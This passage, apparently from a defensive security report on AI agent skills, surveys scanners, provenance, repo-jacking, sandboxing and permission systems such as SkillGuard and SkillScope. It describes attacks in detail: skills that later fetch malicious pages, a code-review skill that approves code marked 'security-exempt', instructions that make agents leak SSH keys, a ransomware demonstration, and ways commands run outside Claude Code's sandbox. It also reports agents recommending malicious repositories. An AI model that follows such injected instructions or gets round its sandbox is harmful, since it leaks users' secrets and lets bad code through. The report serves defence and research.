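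False-alarm rates may be higher on a benchmark than on an ordinary registry, because a benchmark's harmless skills can be unusually hard to judge. Zhao and colleagues' detector flagged roughly 24% of the harmless skills in its benchmark. On their April snapshot of ClawHub, it flagged 2,473 skills, including 627 that people confirmed as malicious. Even if the other 1,846 were all harmless, they would make up only 2.8% of the registry's harmless skills.

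About one alarm in four was correct, which is far better than one in 36. But most of the correct alarms were for skills from two publishers. Without their 552 skills, 75 of the remaining 1,921 alarms were correct, or about one in 26. A scanner's alarms look much more reliable when someone is flooding the registry with copies of the same attack.

### What human review adds

In the calculation, a reviewer would have to examine about 513 skills to find 14 malicious ones. At ten minutes each, that would take around 86 hours. The review would keep 499 harmless skills from being wrongly blocked, provided that reviewers can tell them from the malicious ones.

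The review by Etteib and colleagues suggests that it is often difficult to tell whether a skill is malicious. Two of the researchers, with three and five years of experience in computer security, independently read 359 flagged skills. They confirmed 131 as malicious and rejected 27 as false alarms. They classed another 80 as offensive or dual-use, meaning security testing tools that an attacker could also use. The remaining 121, about a third, stayed disputed.

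The paper's reported precision of 83% is 131 divided by 158, so it leaves out the dual-use and disputed skills. Of all the skills reviewed, 36.5% were confirmed malicious. The true share could be much higher if most of the disputed skills were attacks, but the reviewers could not tell from the text whether they were.

Reviewers agreed far more often when they checked the skills that Guo and colleagues had generated. Two people examined 300 and agreed that every one was malicious and correctly labelled. Having records of what each skill did when it ran probably helped them. The task was also much easier than reviewing a registry, because a model had written all the skills to be malicious, with no harmless ones mixed in.

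Neither exercise measures how many malicious skills a reviewer would wrongly approve. That would require giving reviewers realistic time limits and a mix of skills that the researchers already knew to be malicious or harmless.

Unlike scanners and registry reviewers, a reviewer inside a company can ask whether the company wants what the skill does. But their approval covers only the version they read.

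### Whether scanning is worth relying on

Snyk says that blocking skills with critical findings until a person reviews them would stop much of today's malware. MalSkillBench gives this some independent support, since Snyk's scanner caught 77.2% of the real malicious skills and flagged only 2% of the harmless ones.

The reviewing might also be manageable. In Snyk's February audit, 13.4% of skills had a critical finding. ClawHub was gaining about 130 listings a day in early summer, so if the same share of those had critical findings, reviewers would have about 17 new skills to examine each day, plus updates and the backlog of existing skills.

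But the 77.2% probably overstates how well the scanner would do against a new campaign. Guo and colleagues found the real skills by starting from public reports, which scanner companies could also have used to improve their rules. On the full benchmark, which covers a wider range of attacks, Snyk's recall was 28.7%, and holding flagged skills for review would not stop the ones it missed.

Trail of Bits argued in June 2026 that scanning cannot reliably detect malicious skills. Openly malicious skills that the firm created passed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. The firm notes that an attacker can test a skill against a scanner as often as necessary before publishing it, while the scanner's developers see only the finished version.

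Trail of Bits also gives an example of a harmless skill that looks dangerous. Anthropic's official skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files contain a script that makes the office program LibreOffice load extra code when it starts. Malware uses the same technique to take over other programs. According to the script's description, the code lets LibreOffice work in sandboxes that block a type of connection it needs, and Trail of Bits thinks this is the likely reason for using the technique. Cisco's language model rated the script low risk, while one of Cisco's fixed rules rated it medium risk.

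Blocking only critical findings would let these official skills through, but blocking medium findings too would stop them along with many other honest skills. If an attacker copied the technique and wrote an equally plausible explanation, a scanner would have little in the file to distinguish the attacker's skill from the official ones.

The Trail of Bits tests show that a determined attacker can get past current scanners, but they do not measure how often real attackers succeed. The firm's statement that the scanners "don't work" is too strong, because the scanners caught most of the known malware in MalSkillBench. A clean scan is still weak evidence that a skill is safe, especially for a company that attackers might single out.

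Trail of Bits recommends that organisations keep agents with sensitive access away from public marketplaces and use curated collections, such as the one it publishes. In a curated collection, people must approve every skill before anyone installs it, whereas Snyk's proposal has them examine only the flagged ones. A company that uses thirty skills can review every one, but ClawHub has tens of thousands and needs scanners to decide which ones its reviewers read.

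## Provenance, versions and updates

A company that has reviewed its agents' skills still needs to know that the agents run the versions it reviewed. Provenance is evidence of who wrote a file, where it came from and whether it has changed. It cannot show that a skill's instructions are harmless, because a malicious author can sign a file as easily as an honest author can.

### What a hash and a signature prove

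A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character in SKILL.md changes the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody has a practical way to make two different files produce the same one. A reviewer who approves a skill can therefore record its hash, and an installer later accepts the files it receives only if their hash matches the recorded one.

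This is the strictest form of pinning, which means fixing an installed skill to one exact version. Pinning to a label such as "version 1.2" is weaker, because whoever controls the repository may be able to attach the same label to different files.

A publisher creates a digital signature by signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's holder signed exactly these files. An author's signature shows that the skill came from the author or from somebody who stole the author's key. Theft is a realistic worry, since the attackers in the TrojanPony campaign used a stolen access token to get into a legitimate developer's repositories.

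A registry's signature could be more useful, because it could prove that the registry had approved the signed version. Koc and colleagues describe a plan for such signatures on ClawHub, but the registry had not implemented it as of 31 May 2026.

Hashes and signatures cover only the files they were computed from. If a skill sends the agent to a web page, the agent acts on both the skill and the page's content at that time. The page's owner can change that content at any moment without changing the skill's hash.

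### What registries and agent products offer

ClawHub hosts its skills, so it can give users the same files it scanned. Publishers log in through GitHub, which proves that they control a GitHub account but not that they belong to any company whose name they use.

Holzbauer and colleagues found in March 2026 that skills.sh does not require publishers to log in. The registry adds a skill when somebody who has left usage reporting on installs it with the skills.sh command-line tool. A listing therefore shows only that somebody installed the skill, not who wrote it. SkillsDirectory requires a GitHub login and moderates submissions, but both registries' command-line tools download skills from their authors' repositories.

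According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic lets organisations manage plugins for web users and for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. Administrators can use this to offer employees a curated collection of plugins.

A team using Claude Code can also pin a skill without a registry by saving a reviewed copy in the project's .claude/skills folder, and any later change will appear in the project's history. The same method works for rules files, which are already in the project. Users of a custom GPT cannot do this, because its instructions are on OpenAI's servers and the author can edit them.

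### The route from publication to use

The table shows a skill at five stages, on the assumption that the user has pinned it to the hash of a particular version and that the installer checks the hash.

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong | Does pinning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The author uploads the skill, or an index lists its repository | The author uses somebody else's name | No, the user has pinned an impostor's skill |
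| Review | A scanner or a person reads the files | The author changes the files afterwards | Yes, if the user pinned the reviewed version |
| Installation | The installer fetches the files | Somebody has taken over the repository | Yes, the new owner's files do not match |
| Update | The installer fetches newer files | The new version is malicious | Yes, until the user accepts the new version |
| Use | The agent follows the skill and opens pages or packages it refers to | Somebody has changed the outside content | No, the skill's own files still match |

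Researchers have found real skills or plugins with weaknesses at each of these stages, or have tested the attack themselves.

### Publishers with borrowed names

Some registries let publishers group their packages under a prefix called a scope, such as @openclaw. On npm, only verified members of an organisation can publish under its scope, as HEAL Security explains. ClawHub had not enforced this rule for all existing packages, according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*.

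In June 2026, the security firm Manifold Security found 23 plugins under ClawHub's official @openclaw and @clawhub scopes that belonged to unrelated accounts. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that ClawHub had 1,508 plugins at the time, 557 of them with a scope. The 23 were therefore about 4% of the scoped plugins. These figures cover only plugins, so they do not show how common the problem is among skills.

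VPNCentral's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools* reports that Manifold found no outright malicious code in the 23 plugins. The danger was that a later update could add malicious code, since all of the plugins could run code and users had reason to think OpenClaw had written them. Pinning a plugin's version would block such an update, but a user who trusts the name has little reason to refuse a new version.

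Manifold reported the plugins on 17 June, and by 19 June ClawHub had unlisted all of them and added a process for disputing names. Under OpenClaw's documented rules, someone can ask staff to consider reserving, transferring, renaming or hiding a disputed name. But the rightful owner has to notice the impostor and complain, whereas npm stops the impostor from publishing.

An attacker can also use a name that closely resembles a known developer's. The security company Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026). One account copied a known developer's profile and used a name that differed from the developer's by one character. Public registries had more than 600 listings for the malicious repositories. Some registries copied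 the repositories' descriptions, including the links to the malware, so the links appeared on sites that users might trust more.

Agents did not reliably spot the impostors. When Island's researchers asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart, both put the same malicious repository first. When asked for a skill for writing cinematic prompts, Claude Code recommended the genuine one but gave the malicious repository's installation steps in the same answer. In other runs, it examined the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

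### Changes after the scan

Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, tested what happens when an author changes a skill after review. It does not name the marketplace it used, but the description fits skills.sh, where the installer fetches skills from GitHub, install counts come from usage reports, and several outside scanners check each skill. The operator may have fixed some of the weaknesses since the test.

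The marketplace scanned each skill when it first appeared and again once it became popular. Orca published a harmless skill, waited for it to pass the first scan, and then added new instructions to the repository. The marketplace kept showing the clean result for the original version, although users now received the changed files.

Orca also raised the skill's install count to several thousand. The counter accepted reports from anyone without checking that an installation had taken place. The skill then appeared on the marketplace's front page, and real users installed the changed version. The scanners eventually flagged it, and the inflated count may have helped, since a high install count triggered the second scan.

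In another test, Orca's skill had the agent install a second skill with the same name as a popular one maintained by the marketplace's operator. The installer replaced the operator's skill without a warning. An installer could prevent this by recording where each skill came from and refusing to overwrite it with one from a different source.

Orca's third scenario relied on the marketplace's update command, which refreshed every installed skill at once and did not let users pin a skill or see what had changed. An author could therefore publish a harmless skill, wait for people to install it and then add malicious instructions, as the attacker behind the Paperclip clones did in July 2026.

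The test skills sent Orca only the address and name of each computer that ran them. Orca says that all three methods led to code running on users' machines but gives no total, so the test shows that the attacks work but not how far they spread. The marketplace could fix the misleading scan result fairly easily by storing the hash of the files it scanned and removing the clean label when the current files no longer match.

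### Abandoned repositories

A skill's old address can come under someone else's control after its author renames their GitHub account. GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, so an index that still lists the old address keeps working. But somebody else may be able to register the old account name and create a repository with the same name as the original. The redirect then stops, and anyone who installs the skill through the index receives the new owner's files.

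GitHub limits repo-jacking by permanently retiring some combinations of account and repository name. GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) says the company retires a combination only if the repository's use exceeds a certain level, because retired names inconvenience users. Many skills are too new or too obscure to reach that level.

Holzbauer and colleagues looked for abandoned repositories that an attacker could take over. They registered the old account names and entered the old repository names in GitHub's form without creating the repositories. This showed whether GitHub would allow the takeover and left the existing redirects intact.

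Seven repositories were vulnerable, and 121 indexed skills depended on them. Five of the repositories supplied 77 skills on skills.sh, and the other two supplied 44 on SkillsDirectory. These skills made up about 0.1% of the entries in the two indexes. The true number was probably higher, because the researchers could not automate account registration and tested only repositories with at least five stars.

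Most of the affected skills were obscure. On skills.sh, their median download count was 25, and the most popular had 2,032. The researchers kept the old account names registered so that nobody else could take over the repositories.

Pinning to a hash protects a user who recorded it before the takeover, because the attacker's files will not match, but a new user has no earlier hash to compare. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that the two indexes distribute skills directly, as ClawHub does. They note that the Go programming language's package system also has no separate login for publishers but, unlike skills.sh, keeps copies of packages.

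### Instructions that live elsewhere

Some skills are designed to replace their own instructions. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a skill that ran every few hours without supervision. The agent compared its version of the skill with the one on Moltbook's site and, if the site had a newer one, downloaded new copies of SKILL.md and the file with the regular tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reproduce the skill's text in their February 2026 report.

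Whoever controlled the site could therefore give new instructions to every agent that used the skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say Moltbook's operator could have hijacked all 1.5 million of its users this way. The attack they describe is hypothetical, and the number would be lower if some of those accounts had no agent running the skill.

If an agent overwrites a skill's files after installation, an installer that checks the hash only at installation would miss the change. A product would detect it by checking the hash every time it loads the skill.

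Snyk's scanner found unverifiable remote dependencies in 2.9% of ClawHub skills, 2% of the top 100 on skills.sh and 21% of the 76 confirmed malicious skills. The category includes scripts and configuration files that a skill downloads when it runs, as well as instructions fetched from the web, so the 2.9% figure doesn't measure how many skills fetch new instructions.

These dependencies were about seven times as common among the malicious skills as on ClawHub overall, but they are weak evidence of bad intent. If all 76 malicious skills belong to the ClawHub set, only about one in seven skills with such a dependency was confirmed as malicious.

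A skill can also create a risk by naming a package that does not exist yet. The security firm Aikido found skills that told agents to run react-codeshift, an npm package whose name a language model had made up. People had copied the name into 237 repositories. An Aikido researcher registered it before an attacker could, and then saw real attempts to download the package. Pinning one of these skills would have preserved the mistake, and whoever registered the name first would have controlled what the agent ran.

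### The AIR field test

In June 2026, the security firm AIR reported an experiment that combined a harmless skill with a web page that AIR could change later. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to design a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR submitted it to a GitHub collection with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars (The Hacker News, 2026). The skill was accepted after a few days, so it appeared to share the collection's popularity. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

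The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a link. AIR owned the linked site, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. The scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by skills.sh, all passed the skill. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script emailed the user's address to AIR and did nothing else.

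AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. The Hacker News points out that nobody has independently confirmed this figure. AIR also had a reason to make the problem look large, because it was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills.

The method has better support. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) followed the traces that the experiment left on GitHub, including the submission, its review and the skill. The skill file was still in the collection in September. It told the agent to treat the documentation as the authority on how to install the software, and to handle the installation without bothering the user. It contained no command to download a script and no disguised instruction. These traces confirm how the skill got into the collection, but they cannot show how many agents ran the script.

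Hoppe argues that an honest author would have written much the same text for a young product whose installation steps often change. Only the address was wrong, since Google hosts Stitch on its own domain. He thinks that people who did not already know the correct address had no chance of noticing. This is too pessimistic, because a careful reviewer could look up the official site in a minute. But the reviewer has to think of checking who owns each link. Reading the linked page would not have helped, because it showed the real documentation at the time.

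Unlike Moltbook's skill, AIR's did not need any changes to its own files, so its hash would have matched on every use and a signature would have remained valid. Pinning the skill on the day of the review would not have made users any safer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to make skills self-contained and leave updates to the registry. For the Stitch skill, this would mean copying the documentation into the folder, where the hash would cover it. The installer would also have to pin the exact version of any software that the agent installs by following the documentation. The copied text would go out of date whenever Google changed the product, so the author would have to publish new versions and users would have to review them.

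### What curation costs and who does the checking

An open registry lets almost anyone publish immediately, so users get far more choice than in a curated collection, including skills for tasks too unusual for a curator to spend time on. It also leaves automatic scanners and users to check the skills.

Users often judge a skill by its popularity instead of reading it. AIR gained credibility from a collection's stars, and Orca faked thousands of installs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw many malicious skills with significant download counts and warn against treating popularity as a sign of safety.

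They also say that people cannot review skills by hand at the scale of a public registry. Whether they can depends on how fast the registry grows and who pays. At ClawHub's early-summer rate of about 130 new listings a day, reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 22 hours a day, or roughly three full-time reviewers working every day of the week. In March and April, when the average was about 680 a day, it would have taken 14 reviewers. A large company could pay for this, but a volunteer project probably could not.

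These estimates leave out updates, the backlog of existing skills, and uploads that the registry later removed. Ten minutes may also be too little for difficult cases, because experienced reviewers in the study by Etteib and colleagues could not settle about a third of the flagged skills they read.

A single organisation has far fewer changes to review. If a company uses thirty skills and each changes once a month, reviewing each change for ten minutes takes five hours a month. Employees have to wait for new skills and also for security fixes, because a pinned skill keeps its old faults until somebody approves the next version.

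Curators also need a way to withdraw a skill from computers that already have it, because removing it from the collection leaves those copies in place. TechRadar reports that people who had installed the Paperclip clones would not be safe until they deleted them by hand. Even deletion may come too late. Unit 42 describes auto-updater skills from earlier ClawHub campaigns that set up a scheduled task, which kept the attackers connected after the user removed the skill.

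AIR's experiment also shows that curation can fail, since the collection that accepted its skill had a review step. A curator who reads only the submitted files will miss the same attacks as a scanner that reads only those files. A proper review includes checking who owns each outside address and whether the skill needs to fetch anything at all.

Registries could make some of these checks for everyone without judging any skill's instructions. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that registries keep unchangeable copies of skills, authenticate publishers more strongly and retire abandoned names. These measures take less work than having people read every upload, and would have prevented the repository takeovers and made impersonation harder. They would not have stopped AIR, which published under its own control and never needed to alter the skill.

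Hoppe prefers that people protect themselves by writing their own skills. This removes the unknown author, but people then have to do the work that sharing was supposed to save. A skill they wrote themselves can still send the agent to an outside page that a stranger controls.

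## Sandboxes, permissions and user approval

AIR's test skill passed every check on its files because the harmful instructions were on a web page that AIR changed later. Controls that apply while the agent runs can still limit such an attack. A sandbox can block the script's network connection, and an approval prompt gives the user a chance to refuse the command.

### What a sandbox can restrict

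A sandbox can limit which files a program reads or changes, which network addresses it contacts, which commands it runs and which credentials it can use. File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out private files such as SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other computers. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

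A security analyst can run an unknown program in a sandbox with no private files and no network access. An agent in the same sandbox couldn't do much for its user. To answer an email, it has to read the mailbox and send a message. A hostile skill acts through the agent, so it gets whatever access the user's task requires. If the skill gets the agent to send a copy of a message to an attacker, the agent uses the same mailbox and sending permission as it would for a legitimate reply.

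*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, points out that a skill written in prose runs in the model's context window. The only boundary there is the model's ability to follow the right instructions, which prompt injection can bypass. A sandbox can only limit the actions the agent then takes.

### Which of Claude Code's controls are binding

Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to restrict shell commands and any programs they start. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, it is off by default. Once a user turns it on, sandboxed commands can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. A command that needs to reach a new network address normally has to wait for the user's approval.

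Reading is much less restricted. In June 2026, sandboxed commands could by default read most of the computer, including SSH keys and stored AWS credentials, unless users blocked those files, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

The sandbox also does not cover Claude Code's own tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. If a user blocks a key file only in the sandbox settings, the agent may still open it with the file-reading tool. MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as before a tool call) also run outside the sandbox. Users who want one boundary around everything can run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

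Commands can also run outside the sandbox. The sandbox doesn't work on native Windows, and if it can't start on another system, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may retry it outside. In manual mode, the user has to approve the retry unless a rule already allows the command. Settings can turn off both the fallback and the retry.

Users can also exempt commands that don't work in the sandbox. Anthropic warns that exempting a tool such as Docker Compose, which runs programs described in a project file, lets the agent write that file and then run it with the user's full access. A downloaded project can add exemptions through its own settings, unless an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory. Exempt commands still go through the usual permission checks.

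| Control in Claude Code | What it does | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Limits files and network addresses for shell commands | The operating system enforces it once the user turns it on |
| Permission rules | Allow, block or ask about tools and commands | Claude Code enforces them before the action, judging a command by its text |
| Approval prompts | Pause the agent until the user decides | Claude Code enforces them, but some modes skip them |
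| Project trust dialog | Holds back certain parts of a project until the user accepts | Claude Code enforces it |
| A skill's allowed-tools field | Skips prompts for the listed tools | It sets no limit |
| A skill's disallowed-tools field | Removes the listed tools for a time | Claude Code enforces it, but the skill's author writes the list |
| Written instructions, such as "never upload files" | Ask the model to avoid an action | Advisory |

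The name allowed-tools is misleading, because the field only lets the listed tools run without permission prompts and doesn't confine the skill to them. The disallowed-tools field does remove tools, and Anthropic suggests it for skills that work unattended and should never call certain tools. A malicious author would leave this field out, and even when it is present, the restriction ends with the user's next message while the skill's instructions stay in the conversation.

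The trust dialog matters most when a skill folder in a project is also a plugin with its own hooks and MCP servers. Claude Code loads such a plugin only after the user accepts the dialog. Hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access, so accepting the dialog can grant more than approving a sandboxed command would.

Claude Code is stricter with skills that it downloads from a user's claude.ai account. In a local terminal session, it doesn't run the commands that an author has marked in the body of these skills, although it does so for skills stored on the computer.

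None of this automatically applies to other products. Li and colleagues note that the open standard lets a skill declare its capabilities but has no rule for enforcing the declaration.

### One approval and a ransomware attack

After a user approves a skill once, it can behave very differently from what the user expects. Cherny (2025), in *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*, describes a demonstration by Cato Networks, a network security vendor.

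Cherny added a short function to Anthropic's open-source skill for making animated GIFs. The function's name suggested that it processed the finished image, but it downloaded a script from an outside address and ran it. In Cato's test environment, this led to the MedusaLocker ransomware encrypting files. Claude did not ask for further approval after the user agreed to run the skill.

Claude had displayed the skill's main script, but the ransomware wasn't in it. Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025) reports that Claude reviewed the visible code before running it but couldn't examine what that code would download. A programmer who read the added function closely could have noticed that it ran outside code, but nobody could have learned from the skill what that outside code would do.

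Cato reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025. Anthropic replied that skills are meant to run code, that Claude asks users before running one and warns them that it may use the skill's "instructions, code, or files", and that users are responsible for choosing skills they trust. Cherny accepts that skills need to run code, but objects that a single approval also covers reading and writing files, opening network connections and running whatever the skill downloads later.

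Anthropic's warning was accurate, but the user still couldn't approve a GIF without also approving everything else. The sandbox now makes this partly possible. With it on, the script would have needed permission to contact a new address. Even if the user had agreed, the ransomware could have encrypted only the folders that sandboxed commands may change. Losing a project folder is still serious, and the user would have had to turn the sandbox on beforehand.

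The test shows what one approval can lead to in a particular setup. Cato both wrote the attack and approved the skill, so the test provides no evidence of how many users would approve it.

### Whether people read repeated prompts

More prompts would narrow the consent gap only if people read them. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic gave "approval fatigue" as one reason for building the sandbox, since people who keep clicking "approve" may pay less attention to what they are approving. This explanation is plausible, but it is not a measurement of the effect.

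In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues also write that consent fatigue makes permission prompts less effective, citing a 2012 study of Android permissions. Android users then saw a list of permissions when they installed an app, whereas a coding agent interrupts people repeatedly while they work. Developers may understand the requests better than phone users did, but they also face many more of them.

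A good test of whether people become less careful about approvals during a session would mix a few harmful requests with many harmless ones and compare how often people refuse the harmful ones early and late in the session. The overall approval rate would not show this, because most requests in ordinary work deserve approval.

Product designers have also looked for ways to ask users for approval less often. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews actions in place of the user. Another mode skips nearly all approval prompts, and Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated environment such as a container. Users can also let sandboxed commands run without approval. A malicious script could then change the project's code without a prompt, but it still could not change files elsewhere.

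### Four attacks against four controls

Different attacks need different access, so no single control works against all of them. The table compares network limits, file limits, approval prompts and separate credentials. Separate credentials give the agent its own account or access tokens, with fewer rights than the user's.

Liu and colleagues give an example of an attack that needs no malicious code, in which a skill tells the agent to summarise the user's SSH keys and include them in its response. In another attack, the skill has the agent install software packages from a source the attacker controls.

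The code-review attack is hidden in the review assistant from *Agent Skills in the Wild*. An attacker would only have to add a "security-exempt" comment to bad code to get that code into a project.

| Attack | Network limits | File limits | Approval prompts | Separate credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script steals credentials | Stop it, unless it can use an approved address | Stop it if they block the credential files | Help if the user checks what the script does | Reduce what the thief can use |
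| The agent puts secrets in its reply | No help | Stop it if they also cover the agent's own file tools | Help if the agent has to ask before reading the file | Reduce what the reply can reveal |
| The skill changes the package source | Stop it if they allow only the usual source | Limit the damage during installation | Help if the user notices the unfamiliar source | Reduce what the package can steal |
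| A code-review skill approves marked code | No help | No help | No help | Help if the agent's account cannot give final approval |

These entries are inferences from how the controls work, not test results, and they assume that the user has set the controls up well.

Network limits are weaker than they may appear in the table. Claude Code's filter checks the site's name but doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic, so if the user has approved GitHub, for example, a script could upload stolen files to the attacker's repository there. Anthropic warns that any setup with outside network access can leak data the agent can read.

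Network limits don't protect secrets in an agent's reply, because the reply travels over a connection the agent needs anyway. If only the user reads the reply, the attacker gains nothing. The attacker can get the secret if the agent posts the reply somewhere public, such as in a bug report, or if the reply contains a link that carries the secret, as in the 2025 demonstration on Claude's website.

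Limiting package sources doesn't help if the malicious package is on the usual registry. The attacker in the Paperclip campaign put two malicious packages there. Limits on the agent's file access also no longer help once the developer runs the finished program outside the sandbox.

The code-review skill is the hardest case because the agent only reads the code and writes a review, as the user asked. There is no unusual file, address or command to block, and the user would at most see a prompt to approve posting the review. If the agent's account cannot give final approval, a person has to decide, but that person may rely on the agent's verdict. The money-radar skill's biased financial advice poses the same problem.

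Network limits could block the code-review skill's other hidden instruction, which was to send parts of the conversation to an address described as analytics. Liu and colleagues read the skill without running it, so they could not observe how often an agent would obey either instruction.

### Permissions for each skill

Phone apps must declare the permissions they need, and *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes the same for skills. Each skill would declare a set of capabilities, each made up of a resource, such as a file, and a level of access to it. The sandbox would allow an action only if the declared capabilities cover the access it requires, so a skill would not get access to a resource just because the user has it.

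Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a system in *SkillGuard*. Each skill has a manifest, a file that lists its permissions and can restrict them, for example to files in the project. SkillGuard runs as a hook before each tool call, works out which permission the call needs and checks it against the policy for the session. For a shell command, a small AI agent also reads the command and any scripts it refers to and infers what they will do.

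In one example, a backup script added to a skill for editing Word documents sends the user's document to an attacker. The skill's manifest doesn't include permission to send data to the web, so SkillGuard blocks the script without needing to determine whether the backup is malicious.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on material from Skill-Inject, using a disguised and an undisguised injection for each of what they call 50 skills. These are probably 50 test cases that share about 23 skills, the number in Skill-Inject, because the skills' manifests contain 171 permissions, an average of 7.4 per skill. The table gives percentages without and with SkillGuard. Its last column covers tasks with disguised injections, excluding cases where the attack could destroy the user's work.

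| Agent and model | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Undisguised attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.0 → 54.0 | 56.0 → 36.0 | 92.9 → 92.9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24.0 → 6.0 | 48.0 → 14.0 | 97.6 → 78.0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 4.0 → 2.0 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 70.7 → 70.7 |
| All three | 35.3 → 20.7 | 36.7 → 18.0 | 87.1 → 80.6 |

SkillGuard stopped roughly half of the undisguised attacks and about two in five of the disguised ones. It helped most in Codex, but it also reduced task completion most there, from 40 of 41 tasks to 32. Pan and colleagues call this a slight decrease, but a developer would probably turn off a system that made one task in five fail. SkillGuard also increased the agents' token use by 24.7% on average.

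For Claude Code, successful attacks fell from two to one and from three to two, which is too small a change to show an effect. Haiku 4.5 already resisted most of the attacks and sometimes failed to get far enough in a task for an attack to work.

The researchers wrote the manifests themselves, from the safe versions of the skills. A malicious author would write the manifest too, and could declare web access for a supposed backup feature. The results are therefore better evidence about honest skills that an attacker has altered, without being able to alter the manifest, than about skills that were malicious from the start.

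A broad permission also leaves room for attack. A skill may have a good reason to send data to one website, but permission to use the web may let it send data to any other. Pan and colleagues conclude that some high-risk permissions need lists of approved destinations.

The experiment didn't involve real users. The researchers automatically approved every request that a manifest covered, and they call the measured protection a lower bound because a person might refuse some of these requests. But their design can also ask the user about actions the manifest doesn't cover, and a tired user might approve those. About three quarters of the permissions they identified in a sample of SkillsMP skills were at the "dangerous" or "system" level, so asking about each one would produce many approval requests.

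SkillGuard does limit what an approval covers. If a user allows an action for the whole session, the original restrictions still apply, so permission to change files in the project doesn't extend to the rest of the computer. However, all the skills loaded in a session add to a single list of permissions, so one skill may be able to use a permission that another declared. That would bring back the problem of skills that are safe separately but not together. Giving each skill its own sandbox, one of the options in *SoK*, would avoid this for scripts, but the skills' instructions would still reach the model together.

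### Permissions for each task

Even an accurate manifest can allow too much, because a skill rarely needs all its permissions for every request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill called deep-work, which records and charts periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for last week's chart, the skill also tells the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, along with the user's command history and details that identify the computer.

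Wu and colleagues judge each action against the user's request. They call an action a excessive under request p if

type(a) ∈ T and (not Auth(a, p) or Unnec(a, p)).

T is a set of sensitive action types, such as reading private data, sending data outside, running commands and making lasting changes. Auth(a, p) means the request p authorises the action a. Unnec(a, p) means the agent could do what the user asked without the action. Sending a report to Telegram would be acceptable if the user had asked for it.

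SkillScope maps the steps in a skill's instructions and code, generates requests that would trigger them, and runs the skill with and without each suspicious step. It then rewrites the skill so that an excessive step can run only when the task calls for it. It found excessive actions in 6,590 (9.6%) of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. A careless developer can also write a skill that does more than the user asked, so these skills are not necessarily malicious.

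In SkillScope's tests, the rewritten skills performed 88.56% fewer excessive actions, and the agents still completed every legitimate task. That is a much better trade-off than SkillGuard's, but the studies used different skills and counted different things. SkillGuard's figures are for attacks designed to fool an agent, while many of SkillScope's cases may result from careless design.

SkillScope's protection also depends on whether the excessive step is in a script or in written instructions. A condition added to a script is ordinary code that the computer will execute, but one added to written instructions probably works only if the model follows it, which makes it advisory, like a warning in CLAUDE.md.

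The code-review skill would also be difficult for SkillScope to detect. A false approval is part of the answer the user requested, so it may not count as a sensitive action. To detect it, someone would have to check whether the review was correct, for example by giving the agent code with a known flaw and the "security-exempt" remark.

Both studies evaluated systems that their own researchers built. They provide no evidence on how well Claude Code's built-in sandbox protects against malicious skills, how much separate credentials reduce the damage, or how often real users refuse a harmful request.
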